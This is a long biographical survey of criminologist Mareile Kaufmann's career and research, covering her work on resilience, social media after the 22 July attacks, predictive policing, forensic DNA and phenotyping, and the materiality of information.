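# Mareile Kaufmann: career and research on surveillance and algorithmic policing

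## Education, doctorate and work at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, 2003 to 2021

Mareile Kaufmann is a criminologist and a professor in the Department of Criminology and Sociology of Law at the University of Oslo. She studies how people build and use surveillance and prediction technologies, and she is best known for interviews with the makers and users of crime-prediction software. The University of Oslo lists intelligence officers, forensic scientists, algorithm designers, hackers, artists and children among the people she has interviewed or worked with. Her doctorate was about the call for citizens to be "resilient" in emergencies, but some of the ideas in her policing research first appear in it.

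A few terms recur throughout Kaufmann's work. Surveillance means systematically watching people or gathering information about them, usually to manage or influence what they do. Dataveillance is surveillance by collecting and analysing data about people. An algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a problem by computation. Predictive policing uses data analysis to forecast where crime is likely or who may be involved, so that police can act beforehand. Kaufmann approaches all of these through science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use science and technology.

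### Studies and first jobs

Kaufmann took a BA in cultural sciences at the European University in Frankfurt (Oder) from September 2003 to September 2006, and spent the winter of 2005–06 studying sociology and criminology at the University of Essex. She then took an MA in international criminology at Hamburg University, from October 2006 to September 2008, and later completed a doctorate in the same subject there. The dates come from her CV, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) keeps online as a historical record.

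Kaufmann led projects at step21, which calls itself an "Initiative for Tolerance and Responsibility", from January 2007 to the end of 2009. She worked there during most of her master's degree and for more than a year after it. She was also an assistant teacher in criminology at Hamburg in the winter of 2008–09.

Kaufmann published her first book, *Ethnic Profiling and Counter-Terrorism* (2010), the year she joined PRIO. In it, she weighed the expected benefits of ethnic profiling in Europe against its errors and side effects. A profile can include too many innocent people and still miss attackers who do not fit it. A terrorist group that knows the profile can also send someone else, an effect known as substitution. Profiling also harms the social life of the targeted community. She ended with a proportionality test for judging whether the benefit of a measure justifies the harm it does to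 people's rights. The analysis is theoretical and uses European cases as illustrations.

At PRIO, Kaufmann was a research assistant in the Security Programme during 2010, a doctoral researcher from January 2011 to January 2016, and a senior researcher from February 2016. She was a guest researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, from March to June 2012, at ETH Zürich in September and October 2012, and at the Université de Montréal in May 2016. During her later years at PRIO she also held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Oslo. By 2019 the PRIO post was the minor one, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Mareile Kaufmann, Ph.D*.

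### The thesis on resilience

In security policy, resilience means the ability of a society or system to absorb a shock and recover. Kaufmann asked how making resilience the aim affects governing and the people governments are meant to protect.

Her first plan, described on the Research School on Peace and Conflict's *Mareile Kaufmann* page, was to study the aftermath of the London bombings and of terror warnings in Europe through interviews and visits to emergency exercises. The finished thesis was rather different and dealt with the internet throughout. In it she examined internet policy, cyber-security exercises, and the use of social media to cope with a shock. She defended it at Hamburg on 28 January 2016; PRIO names J. Peter Burgess and Susanne Krasmann as her supervisors.

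Kaufmann (2016) begins her argument in *Resilience* with how security officials describe the world. As long as they think of danger as risk, they can try to estimate it and keep it out. Once they describe society as a web in which everything is connected, disruption looks both unavoidable and unpredictable, so estimating it becomes much less useful and they have to rely on knowing how to respond. Security then changes from a condition that a state provides into something people do after the disruption has begun. Citizens have to organise themselves, political leaders "enable" them to do so, and a breakdown counts as a chance to learn.

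In this argument, digital networks make the picture of a tightly connected world more believable, and so make resilience look more necessary. They also allow emergency planners to measure, index and run algorithms over the traces that people leave online, and to plan their response around whatever regularities emerge. Kaufmann wrote that the pattern had become a new "epistemological authority", meaning that planners accept it as a source of knowledge. In her policing research, "pattern" has the narrower sense of a regularity that software or an analyst finds in recorded crime data and treats as a guide to future crime.

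This account is convincing about how officials talk, but less so about what they have given up. Governments that speak of unavoidable shocks still try to prevent them, for example through predictive policing, the subject Kaufmann turned to next.

### Facebook and Twitter on 22 July 2011

Half a year into Kaufmann's doctorate, Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a car bomb in Oslo and then shot dead sixty-nine at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. In *Resilience 2.0*, Kaufmann (2015) studied the aftermath as a case of people organising themselves without instructions. She interviewed 20 social media users aged roughly 18 to 31 who lived in Oslo at the time. She found them by snowball sampling, in which each participant leads the researcher to others, and sorted the transcripts using more than 150 theme codes.

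Social media were among the first places where seven of the twenty interviewees learned of the attacks. They tended to go to online newspapers for facts, Twitter for analysis, and Facebook for personal statements and feelings. More than 64,000 people joined a Facebook event to show that they were in Oslo and unhurt. Interviewees also described people on Utøya who asked for help on social media because speaking aloud or receiving a call would have endangered them.

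Kaufmann grouped the uses into eight functions, four related to the immediate response and four to grief and coping, and identified a difficulty with each. Information spread quickly, but so did rumours. Of the 20, 18 mentioned how soon posts blaming Muslims appeared, and some had been harassed as a result. One person on Utøya posted a hiding place to calm worried followers, but the gunman could have read the post too. Many valued the feeling of national unity, but it left little room for anger or awkward questions.

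Kaufmann argued that Facebook and its users influenced each other. Users turned the network into an unplanned emergency service, while its format affected what help they could give and how far a message travelled. This is an early form of what her later work treats as co-constitution, the idea that people and technologies shape each other, so that neither alone produces a result. In keeping with this, she defines agency broadly, as the capacity to act or make a difference, and attributes it to technologies as well as people.

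A sample of twenty young people recruited through one another can show which uses existed, but not how common they were or whether they helped anyone recover. Kaufmann did not set out to answer the question about recovery, and she left open how the victims themselves experienced the online mourning.

### A criticism of resilience policy

In February 2015 the journal *Security Dialogue* published a special issue on resilience that Kaufmann edited with Myriam Dunn Cavelty and Kristian Søby Kristensen. In their introduction, *Resilience and (in)security* (Dunn Cavelty, Kaufmann and Kristensen 2015), the editors argued that the word covers diverse and sometimes contradictory practices, so researchers should study resilience in the plural. They proposed asking, in each case, what kind of person a policy presupposes or produces and how it links past, present and future emergencies. *Security and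 the performative politics of resilience* (Brassett and Vaughan-Williams 2015), an article in the issue, applied these questions to British civil contingencies policy, covering both critical infrastructure protection and preparation for humanitarian emergencies.

Scholars in this literature commonly object that resilience policy shifts the work of security onto the people in danger. They call this "responsibilization", and many see it as neoliberal because it leaves individuals to manage through their own initiative what the state once promised to handle. On this view, emergency exercises train people to take on that work.

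In *Exercising emergencies*, Kaufmann (2015) used a cyber-security exercise to examine whether participants act only as they have been drilled to. She drew on the philosopher Spinoza's idea of affect, roughly the state of being moved by something, as the beginning of action, and concluded that participants also act on their own initiative. But she argued that in both cases the resilient person has no choice but to act. Almost the only way out is powerlessness, the inability to do anything, and a policy built on self-organisation cannot easily accommodate someone in that state.

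Kaufmann acknowledged that her Norwegian material was somewhat at odds with the idea that the state offloads its duties onto isolated individuals. No government programme had asked the people of Oslo to organise themselves on Facebook, and they looked after each other as well as themselves. In the thesis, she deals with this by distinguishing resilience "as a principle", which requires people to act but leaves them some room to choose how, from resilience "as a program", which also prescribes how they act and so extends control further into their lives.

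The criticism is strongest against programmes. In the first minutes of a disaster, before help arrives, people must often fend for themselves whatever the policy is. The damaging charge would be that officials use resilience as a reason to provide less help, and showing this would require evidence about budgets and staffing more than about exercises and posts. *Resilience as the policing of critique* disputes Mark Neocleous's claim that resilience served state control and capitalism, arguing that the idea rose without any particular set of actors promoting it.

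### From the thesis to the book

Routledge published Kaufmann's second book, *Resilience, Emergencies and the Internet* (Kaufmann, 2017), a year after the thesis defence. The book keeps the thesis's central claim that belief in an interconnected and unpredictable world turns security from a promise of protection into resilience. It also keeps the cases of social media, cyber-exercises and internet policy, with the collection of digital data as a fourth. The subtitle, *Security In-Formation*, is a pun on the ideas that security now depends on information and is always still in formation.

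A later text explains the chapter title "From program to programming". An institution's resilience programme gives people a framework for organising themselves, and an app can do the same in code. In 2011 the people of Oslo improvised a way to report that they were safe, which Facebook's Safety Check has since turned into a standard feature. In *Programming and editing resilience?*, Kaufmann (2018) asked how else such software affects a country's response to a crisis, particularly whose voices it leaves out.

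She built the argument on her colleagues' studies of the Norwegian press. After the attacks, editors stressed unity, heavily moderated or closed comment sections, and gave little space to dissent. Conflicts surfaced later, including disputes between groups of victims over what counted as legitimate debate. Kaufmann worried that ranking and filtering algorithms might have the same effect less noticeably, since users seldom know what a platform has not shown them. She also cited contrary evidence from Seth Flaxman and colleagues, whose research associated the same online channels with more exposure to the other political side. The chapter is best read as a warning, because its evidence of harm concerns human editors and the "toxicity" filters it discusses were not yet in use when she wrote.

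### Projects at PRIO

That chapter came out of NECORE, the project where Kaufmann's contribution is easiest to trace. Henrik Syse led it from January 2013 to October 2017, and the Research Council of Norway funded it. According to PRIO's *Negotiating Values* page, the project studied how Norwegians negotiated values and identity after 22 July. The interviews were part of the project, and Kaufmann contributed the work on digital media. In an article in the newspaper *VG* on the fourth anniversary, the team credited her research for its call for more debate about the consequences of technology in emergencies, including the risk that sensitive information becomes public.

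In *Ethical Challenges of Internet Research on 22/7*, Kaufmann (2013) discussed the ethics of studying what people wrote online on the day of the 22 July attacks in Norway. Much of it was publicly available, but people wrote in shock, often without thinking of themselves as speaking in public. Anonymising everyone would protect them, but some regard themselves as authors and want to be quoted. Kaufmann decided case by case whether material was public or private, and whether it was sensitive.

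DIGICOM, short for Communicating Risk in the Digital Age, ran from February 2014 to February 2018. PRIO listed Kaufmann in the original team, led by J. Peter Burgess; Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert later replaced him. The researchers had observed that authorities and news media no longer had a near-monopoly on telling the public what was dangerous. They set out to study how officials, journalists and social media users now interact over natural disasters, terrorism and cyber-attacks, and to draw up a policy roadmap. Kaufmann's findings on how people sifted rumours on 22 July are directly relevant to the study of these interactions.

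Kaufmann co-led the working group "Digital Matters" in NordSTEVA, a Nordic centre of excellence for research on security technologies and societal values (2014 to 2019). She also headed the Critical Data Network, for which she held a small personal grant from the Research Council of Norway.

Two larger projects began in January 2020 and were still running when Kaufmann left PRIO in 2021. Åshild Kolås led e-Topia, on how digital government and internet-connected devices are changing everyday life in India and China and affecting international relations. Greg Reichberg led Warring with Machines, on military uses of artificial intelligence and how virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that focuses on character more than rules or outcomes, can help in judging them. The University of Oslo marks both grants as a "common effort" in its list of Kaufmann's awards, so she had a share in them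 without leading either project.

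## Research on predictive policing, with Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese

Kaufmann's work on predictive policing consists mainly of a prize-winning journal article and three book chapters, published between 2018 and 2021. In them she asks how software makers and police officers arrive at a crime prediction, and how much of the result comes from the people rather than the software.

The idea of predictive policing was then about ten years old. Galis, Gundhus and Vradis (2025) report in *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing* that William Bratton, the Los Angeles police chief, allegedly coined the term. By 2008 he was speaking widely about his department's use of data analysis to anticipate gang violence. The US National Institute of Justice hosted two symposiums on the subject, and consultants and software companies soon saw a market.

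Kaufmann wrote the article with Simon Egbert, of the University of Hamburg's Institute for Criminological Research, and Matthias Leese, of the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zürich. In 2017 and 2018 Egbert did an ethnographic study of prediction technologies and their effects on police practice. Susanne Krasmann, one of Kaufmann's thesis supervisors, led the project, and *Predictive Policing* (Egbert and Krasmann 2019) is its final report. Leese studied the social effects of technology and co-edited the volume that contains Kaufmann's 2019 chapter. Kaufmann's interviewees included the people who write the software. In their book *Criminal Futures* (2020), Egbert and Leese drew on three years of field research in Germany and Switzerland to argue that police organisation and culture matter as much as the software.

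### The "life story" of an algorithm

For *Who connects the dots?* (2019), Kaufmann examined seven software models and interviewed 11 experts, including developers, programmers and police staff. She had expected to write mainly about how algorithms affect police work, but she could not explain this without also explaining what people had done to the data, settings and output. She therefore organised the paper as the algorithm's life story, from before its creation to its use.

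The account begins with the choice of what to forecast. One developer's team does not look at any data until its stakeholders have made that choice.

The developers disagreed about which data to use. Some wanted to connect every database they could get. One suggested that the number of people buying headache medicine might be relevant, though he added that most countries do not record it and probably should not. Others used only the type, place and time of each crime, and one burglary program also used data on the stolen goods. Even a huge database contains only what someone decided to record, so the broad approach still involves choices, although it may sound more neutral because nobody seems to be choosing.

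A police officer told Kaufmann that about 20% of the police register 80% of the information in the database. If so, the software works largely from what a minority of officers notice and take the trouble to enter. Another interviewee said his program uses only incidents that led to a formal report, so it doesn't include an officer's chat with a woman on her front steps. Recording when police gained control of a scene also takes judgement, since it might be when they handcuffed someone or when they gave first aid to a gunshot victim. Some police stations made officers write a short account of why they found something suspicious, because colleagues could not tell from the data.

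Developers then remove what they regard as errors, sort the entries into categories and often add outside material such as Twitter posts or commercial databases. Some do this by hand. One developer said that cleaning up the data and the algorithm would reduce predictive accuracy and leave everybody "equally worse off", and that policy makers had to decide whether this was a good trade. The argument depends on measuring accuracy against the existing records, which need cleaning because they may be wrong.

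To train the software, programmers have it predict crimes that have already been reported, without access to the list of reports. Most of its predictions are wrong at first, so it changes its parameter settings and tries again, millions of times, keeping the settings that did better. Once it identifies the reported crimes well enough, one copy goes into use while another continues to adjust on a separate computer. People also play a large part in this process. Criminologists may choose the basic parameters, programmers turn them into code and police officers approve the result, and each handover involves some interpretation.

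However, people do not choose all of the software's settings. In one program, the phases of the moon turned out to be relevant to the predictions. The developer knew of no literature that explained this, but guessed that people may see more outdoors at full moon and stressed that the model does not treat the moon as the cause of crime. The link could also be a coincidence, because a program that tries enough variables will find some that fit past crimes by chance. The only way to identify these is to check the program's predictions against new crimes.

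One interviewee told Kaufmann that many officers who tested the programs were frustrated when a forecast left out a place where they expected crime. Some developers thought that officers' informal knowledge of a neighbourhood could improve the software. Another developer was surprised by the officers' scepticism, arguing that officers have biases too and take longer to decide. Such disagreements are hard to settle because the software tends to give results without reasons. One interviewee saw no need for reasons as long as the results were good, but another wanted them because an officer who knows why a program predicts burglaries can give better advice to someone whose flat has just been burgled.

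On patrol, officers still have to decide what to do with a forecast. The makers of one program worried that a force might flood every hot spot with patrols and end up "policing the poor minority communities", which was not the program's purpose. Another interviewee proposed that officers redo the assessment when they and the computer disagree about a risk. A third advised against real-time forecasts because officers would spend their shifts looking at their phones. The officer who gave the 20% figure found it hard to know how the arrests that follow a forecast affect the formula behind the next one.

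### Who makes the prediction

Kaufmann concludes that people and software make predictions together. The software combines more information than any officer could, and it can drop or add parameters without anyone's approval. But it can find only what its instructions and data allow, and people helped shape both. Its output has no effect until someone acts on it. When she asked one interviewee whether people would be out of the loop, the interviewee replied that someone needs to push the "On" button. Kaufmann had already applied this idea, co-constitution, to Facebook users in Oslo, but here she describes the steps much more fully.

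Part of the conclusion follows from Kaufmann's definition of agency. If agency is the capacity to make a difference, then a paper form has it, because a fact with no box on the form stays out of the database. A critic who reserves agency for beings with intentions could accept all her observations and describe them as people using tools. Kaufmann leaves open whether algorithms have awareness or intentions. Her list of the places where a prediction could have turned out differently is the more useful result under either definition.

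Responsibility is hard to assign when a whole network produces a prediction, because everyone in it can point to someone else, as the developer who left fairness to the policy makers did. Kaufmann does not settle who should answer for a bad forecast, but someone investigating one could use her account to work out who decided what.

She had begun this line of argument in a 2018 chapter, "The Co-Construction of Crime Predictions", on how digital data, software and human beings interact. People and machines read and write differently, so turning a police report into data, or data into advice for an officer, always requires interpretation. In *Predictive Policing Beyond Tools*, a talk from her time at PRIO, Kaufmann placed the argument among earlier criticisms. Critics had objected that prediction tools threaten the presumption of innocence and due process, and that their variables are secret.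 More recently, they had argued that the tools themselves can change society. Kaufmann asked who acts when people make and use the software, and which parts of it anyone can understand.

Kaufmann and Leese returned to the subject in "Information In-formation" (2021), a chapter on algorithmic policing. Its title applies the pun from Kaufmann's 2017 book to information, the subject of her later *Making Information Matter*.

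### The politics of patterns

*Predictive Policing and the Politics of Patterns*, by Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese, appeared online in December 2018 and in print in 2019. Kaufmann had described in her thesis how emergency planners accept patterns as a source of knowledge. The article argues that digital tools reinforce the authority of patterns in police work, and it uses research on both the software and police practice to question that authority.

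Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese distinguished four ideal types of pattern identification. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified model for comparing real cases, which rarely match it exactly. The four types reflect different understandings of crime, so there is no single logic of patterns that every good program would follow.

Risk terrain modelling, which R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* describes, maps features such as bus stops and liquor stores, and so treats crime as something that certain surroundings encourage. The network software discussed in Kaufmann's interviews links people to one another, and can connect someone to a criminal group even if no database lists that person as convicted or suspicious. The same offences might lead police to focus on a street if they use the first tool and on a person if they use the second.

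"Political" here means that a choice between ways of reasoning about crime affects whom the police watch, and that the finished pattern hides this choice. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the pattern also obscures how this reasoning feeds back into police culture. Kaufmann took the same view in a talk announced in the University of Oslo's *Algorithms in Law Enforcement* (2019): the tools have "their own politics", though they may also make law enforcement more efficient.

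For some crimes, a software maker could fairly argue that the theory behind a forecast hardly matters if the forecast comes true. Burglary victims often call the police themselves, if only for the insurance, so burglary records do not depend much on where officers patrol. But police mostly record the drug offences they go looking for, so a forecast that sends officers back to the same streets tends to produce records that confirm it. Accuracy also does not determine which crimes should be forecast.

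The article won the Radzinowicz Prize for 2019. The editors of the British Journal of Criminology, which published it, award the prize each year to the work they judge to contribute most to knowledge of criminal justice issues and the development of criminology. The prize is named after the criminologist Sir Leon Radzinowicz, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Radzinowicz prize winners revealed*.

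### How far the evidence goes

Kaufmann thought watching the software in use would have been the ideal method, but it would have meant travelling to at least five countries on three continents, so she chose interviews. She learned what people say about their work but didn't see them do it. Developers have a product to defend, and an officer who insists that human judgement comes first may still follow the software on a busy night.

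Eleven people is also a small number for seven products, and Kaufmann identifies them only by letter. Anonymity may have made them more candid, but it prevents readers from checking most of their remarks against a particular program. The 20% figure is one officer's estimate. These problems do not undermine her central claim, because examples are enough to support it. If people decide what to record and how to train the software in even a few systems, those systems' predictions do not come from calculation alone.

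Kaufmann did not measure whether the forecasts were right or whether they reduced crime. Most of her interviewees expected the police to become more efficient, but Vepřek, Sibert and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Effectiveness*, found no conclusive evidence that predictive policing reduces crime. The representatives of three German state police forces they interviewed did not claim that their own programs directly reduced it. The R Street Institute calls the results of place-based prediction mixed. One speaker in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) recommended rigorous research, particularly randomised controlled trials. Anyone running such a trial would still need research like Kaufmann's, because even an accurate forecast cannot reduce crime if officers ignore it.

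Researchers have now done some fieldwork on whether officers ignore forecasts. *The Practice of Predictive Identification* cites a study by Sandhu and Fussey in which officers resisted the systems more than they complied, much like the frustrated testers in Kaufmann's interviews. The article also notes that researchers still know little about why police departments adopt these systems.

Giorgos Mattes, in a chapter on the Swedish police in the volume by Galis and colleagues, cites the article on patterns for the stronger criticism that predictive policing can lead to the over-policing of certain communities. The article helps explain how that could happen, but a researcher would need figures on patrols and stops to establish that it has happened somewhere.

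Another chapter in that volume fits less easily with Kaufmann's picture of officers and algorithms collaborating. Emils Ķīlis and Anda Adamsone-Fiskovica studied digital speed cameras in Latvia and found that the technology reduces officers' ability to judge a case in context. Officers have to accept the output without fully understanding how the system produced it. People still shape the result by designing the system and choosing its settings, but the officer's share has become very small. Co-constitution is compatible with almost any division of labour between people and machines, so whether an officer could have overruled the machine depends on the particular system.

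### The 2025 afterword

One of Kaufmann's interviewees had forecast that predictive policing would be standard police procedure in ten years. Six years after she published the remark, Galis and colleagues wrote that the concept had been losing prominence over the past decade. Police were still interested in data, but there were now more names for their use of it. In Denmark, where the police use a version of Palantir's Gotham platform called POL-INTEL, descriptions of the system vary between predictive policing, intelligence-led policing and "deriving hypotheses from data". An interviewee in Sweden said the STATUS system there had a little predictive functionality but made no "real predictions".

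Kaufmann's afterword to the volume, "Pre + diction", is about this vocabulary. Many scholars have studied the "pre-" in words such as prediction, prevention and pre-emption, and what it means to govern by looking ahead. She turns to the "diction": which words people choose, how they use them in debate, what effects the words have and whether their audience understands them. The term "predictive policing", she writes, can mean many things, and this vagueness allows it to draw in other terms, including "polycrisis" (several crises at once) and "interoperability" (the ability of different computer systems to exchange data). Talk of a polycrisis encourages close surveillance and precautionary measures, both of which can easily become intrusive.

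Her best example comes from the chapter by Pernille Skjevrak and Helene Gundhus on a crime-prevention programme that sorts young people into green, yellow and red. The colours hide the data cleaning and personal judgements behind them, and sometimes even the factors that led to the category. Officers still relied mainly on the colour when deciding what to do. Kaufmann and colleagues had described much the same problem in patterns.

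Kaufmann argues that undesired effects most often arise when predictive knowledge isn't communicated in a form its audience can understand. This probably overstates the role of communication, since an officer who understood why a teenager was "red" could still follow that teenager too closely. Skjevrak and Gundhus found that some staff pushed aside worries about stigma, and that efficiency targets may have encouraged over-policing.

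Kaufmann ends by asking how to design systems that make police work more accountable, and how to find and address loopholes in existing rules, including the exceptions in the EU's AI Act. She hopes readers of the volume will learn to appreciate some types of prediction and help correct others.

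## Professor in Oslo: forensic DNA, information and digital criminology

Kaufmann's predictive policing research was part of her postdoctoral project at the University of Oslo, where she is now a professor. Since 2021 her main subject has been forensic DNA, and she asks the same question about it.

### The move to Oslo

Kaufmann probably joined the University of Oslo as a postdoctoral fellow in 2016. She gave that year to the university newspaper Uniforum, and the university lists seminars she taught from that autumn, although PRIO dates the fellowship from 2019. The call was open, so she could design her own project, and she has described getting the fellowship as the turning point of her career. From autumn 2017 she also taught her own course on surveillance.

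The Nordic Research Council for Criminology still described her as a postdoc on 25 January 2021 (NSfK, 2021). The University of Oslo made her a permanent professor later that year, when she was 38, and its account mentions no associate professorship in between.

As of late 2026 Kaufmann is a professor in the Department of Criminology and Sociology of Law and leads two research projects, Digital DNA and Bodies of Evidence, both due to end this year. She sits on the editorial boards of *Qualitative Research* and the *Nordic Journal of Criminology*. In 2023 she won the university's Award for Young Researchers, a 250,000-kroner prize for people aged 40 or under.

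### Digital DNA

Digital DNA is about how digital technology changes DNA evidence and how DNA changes digital technology. The European Research Council funds it with a starting grant from its 2020 call, worth about 16.4 million kroner. Norwegian police once sent DNA to the laboratory only in serious cases, but after a 2008 reform they commonly sent it from any crime scene. Laboratory equipment was also becoming more digital. Kaufmann told the University of Oslo that researchers had considered the ethics and law of the new techniques but had neglected how the techniques shape the evidence itself.

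In *DNA / big genome data*, Kaufmann (2025) describes how forensic DNA analysis moved from laboratory techniques to algorithms. Forensic laboratories have mostly compared short tandem repeats, places in the DNA where a short sequence is repeated and the number of repeats varies between people. Early techniques displayed them as a sort of barcode on a membrane, and analysts compared the barcodes without a computer. Once laboratories stored the profiles as data, they could search for matches across databases and national borders. Newer machines read far more of the DNA at once, which helps with degraded samples and traces containing several people's DNA. They also detect single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where people's DNA differs by one letter. Some SNPs are associated with visible traits or disease.

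With this extra information, police can do more than check whether two samples come from the same person. In a familial search, which the UK introduced in 2002, they look for partial matches that may belong to relatives of whoever left the trace. This produces a list of people, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the crime. If police search the databases of consumer ancestry services, the list can include people who have never had contact with the criminal justice system. Kaufmann sees a shift from identifying individuals towards making predictions about groups.

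Even an ordinary match is a probability, and scientists argued throughout the 1980s and 1990s about how to collect samples and calculate that probability. *DNA as in‐formation* (Kaufmann, 2022) identifies choices that remain. A portable sequencer can produce a result within hours but tends to be less sensitive than laboratory equipment, so investigators have to choose between a quick provisional answer and a better one later. Databases differ in what they store and who may use them, and DNA data are hard to destroy once several databases hold copies. The title reuses Kaufmann's pun on information, because DNA takes a new form at each stage. She wants forensic scientists to tell lawyers and the public where they used their discretion. According to the University of Oslo, she has presented a model of the "DNA life cycle" to Norway's national crime investigation service as a tool for finding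 where discretion is used.

Maja Vestad joined the project as a doctoral researcher in February 2022, and Silje Anderdal Bakken, a sociologist who had studied drug dealing on social media, became its postdoctoral fellow. The doctoral post, as advertised on Karrierestart, was to involve interviews and fieldwork in the UK and Norway. The EU research database CORDIS lists nine publications up to 2026 on its page *The changing relationships between digital technologies, DNA and evidence*. Kaufmann wrote or co-wrote five of them, including an article with Bakken on cooperation between consumer DNA-testing companies and the police. Vestad wrote the other four alone, on subjects such as the persistence of low-tech methods and the management of stored evidence. In *From crime scenes to digital spaces* (2025), she points out that an object from a crime scene can acquire a new meaning after the case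 has closed, because later techniques may reveal something new in it.

According to the Research Council of Norway's *The changing relationships between digital technologies, DNA and evidence*, the project also set out to study DNA as a storage medium for digital data, but none of the nine titles is about this. So far the published work is mostly about how computing affects DNA evidence, with much less on the influence of DNA on computing.

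### Predicting appearance from DNA

Forensic phenotyping means predicting a person's visible traits from a DNA sample. Developers start with a reference database of people whose DNA and appearance are both known. Eye, hair and skin colour vary continuously, so someone has to divide them into categories and decide, for example, where "blue" eyes begin. An algorithm then finds which SNPs tend to occur with each category. When police find DNA that matches nobody on file, a laboratory reads the relevant SNPs and the software uses them to predict the person's categories.

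Predicting a face is harder. Developers record the facial shapes of the people in the database, remove irregularities and build templates, such as a "typical" Northern European face. The algorithm then links SNPs to these shapes. The company Parabon sells police predicted faces, called Snapshots, which they can publish to ask for tips. A Snapshot shows a type of face more than a particular person's, because the developers removed much of what made each reference face distinctive.

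Kaufmann and Vestad (2023), in *Biology and Criminology*, compare DNA phenotyping with the work of Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century Italian who measured skulls and believed he could recognise "born criminals" by their bodies. They admit that the comparison is problematic in some ways. Lombroso's methods would fail today's scientific standards, and he wanted to explain crime, whereas phenotyping is meant only to give police a lead. But in both cases someone decides where a category begins, as Lombroso did when he settled what counted as a normal skull, and that decision is not visible in the finished picture.

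The picture casts suspicion, at least for a while, on everyone who fits the type, an effect Kaufmann and Vestad call "marking". Their example is the 2001 murder of Christine Franke in Orlando, Florida. Police used crime-scene DNA to make an image showing "a black man with brown eyes, black hair and no freckles". A different DNA technique eventually led to a suspect, but the image had already circulated. Citing Victor Toom and colleagues, they add that the burden tends to fall on minorities because the majority population is usually too large to investigate.

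Supporters reply that police need leads when they have no suspect and no match. *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics*, a review, presents phenotyping as a way to narrow down suspects. Another review, *Predicting Physical Appearance from Low Template*, calls it essential for cold cases, mass disasters and badly degraded remains. Parabon says its software has helped solve more than 200 cases, but this is the seller's own figure, and, as the Orlando case shows, police may use a predicted picture in a case that another technique solves. According to *Recreational Genetic Databases, Artificial Intelligence, and Forensic Genetics*, predictions of eye colour can be fairly accurate, while those of facial shape remain much more uncertain. Several European jurisdictions restrict or prohibit parts of the practice.

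Kaufmann herself wrote in 2022 that critics of phenotyping tend to underestimate how carefully forensic scientists test their tools and handle error. But better accuracy would not remove the objection about marking. A predicted trait narrows the search only if most people lack it, so the technique is most useful when it points to a minority. That is also when it casts suspicion on a group that police may already treat unfairly. A defender could say that eyewitness descriptions have always done this, but Kaufmann and Vestad argue that a picture based on genes carries more scientific authority than a witness's memory. That is plausible, but they did not test whether officers treat the two differently.

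They also warned that some researchers are looking for biological profiles of aggression and "antisocial" behaviour, which could bring back Lombroso's search for the causes of crime in the body. Kaufmann has since taken this up in a 2026 conference paper, *Operationalizing the Antisocial*, based on expert interviews and a systematic study of more than 700 research papers. It examines the "antisocial phenotype", an idea that connects genetic research on mental disorders with crime and disorderly behaviour. She argues that computation distances researchers from people's messy lives while giving them the scientific authority to describe some bodies as disordered at the molecular level.

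### Bodies of Evidence

In the Bodies of Evidence project, Kaufmann and her colleagues study what forensic experts, courts and communities do with the dead. The project runs from 2021 to 2026 and has 6.15 million kroner in funding from the Research Council of Norway's scheme for young researchers.

Much of the work concerns South Africa. In 2012, clashes with police at the Marikana platinum mine left 34 striking miners dead and more injured. The police said they acted in self-defence, but their conduct, and that of the mining company and local authorities, drew heavy criticism. The project's postdoctoral researcher is studying how the evidence was handled afterwards. The team is interested in the visible wounds and in how the physical effects of trauma became evidence, including among relatives and miners whom the police had not shot. According to the University of Oslo, the researchers also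 use medical and legal documents from the apartheid era, and ask how local ways of establishing the truth about violence coexist with conventional forensic science.

Kaufmann's part of the project is about technologies for identifying the dead after accidents or in war, such as facial recognition and DNA collection. She asks whether the dead have a right to privacy, and what should happen if someone did not want to be identified. The project describes identification both as technical progress and as an exercise of power over the dead. Any right to remain unidentified would have to be weighed against the strong claim of relatives who are waiting for news.

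### Making Information Matter

Both projects treat evidence as something physical that changes as people work on it. In *Making Information Matter*, Kaufmann (2023) extends this view to information in general. In *Kaufmann's Making Information Matter*, an independent review in *Surveillance & Society*, Unsworth (2024) picks out three of the book's arguments. Information always exists in some material form, so it is not virtual. It is "in-formation", meaning that it keeps changing as people store, sort and reuse it. It also depends on someone or something making it, which applies the idea of co-constitution to information.

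To study this, Kaufmann follows information through a life cycle. It begins with "imaginaries", the ideas people have before any information exists, and continues through generation, storage, curation and processing to death or re-use. Unsworth notes that library and information science has long used a similar cycle, from creation to archiving. Kaufmann's main additions are at the two ends. Starting with imaginaries lets her ask why anyone wanted the information, and "re-use" reflects hackers' comments to her that information can't be controlled once it is online.

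The book applies the method to four practices. Association means linking datasets to find patterns, as in predictive policing. Conversion is what hackers do when they make information work differently, and speculation is her term for how artists imagine other uses of surveillance and identity data. Her account of the fourth, secrecy, draws on conversations with children, their parents and their teachers.

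Children use secrets to make a space of their own when their parents watch them. Sharing a secret also creates trust, so it can matter a great deal to a friendship even though hardly anyone knows it. When Kaufmann asked one boy how he kept a secret, he replied, "I just try not to move my mouth". Unsworth takes this to imply that the secret has a power of its own. A simpler reading is that the boy has to control himself because he wants to tell, and that the power lies in his friendships. Either way, the case is a useful correction to debates that treat secrecy as merely the opposite of transparency, because keeping a secret can also protect a child or a vulnerable adult.

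Unsworth is favourable throughout and recommends the book for university courses. She also places it in an older debate by comparing it with Michael Buckland's 1991 article "Information as Thing". A summary of another review, Policy Commons' *Making Information Matter* (2024), describes Kaufmann's picture of information as "complicated" and likely to interest social scientists and media theorists. The endorsements on her department's page are warmer. In one, Geoffrey Bowker, whose own work is among Kaufmann's sources, says he would choose this book above all others for understanding information today.

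### Digital criminology

Kaufmann's work on policing, DNA and information all falls within what she calls digital criminology. She and Heidi Mork Lomell, a professor in the same department, edited the *De Gruyter Handbook of Digital Criminology*, which its publisher describes as the first handbook of the field. It came out in March 2025 and is free to read online. Its 57 short entries run alphabetically from abuse to vulnerability.

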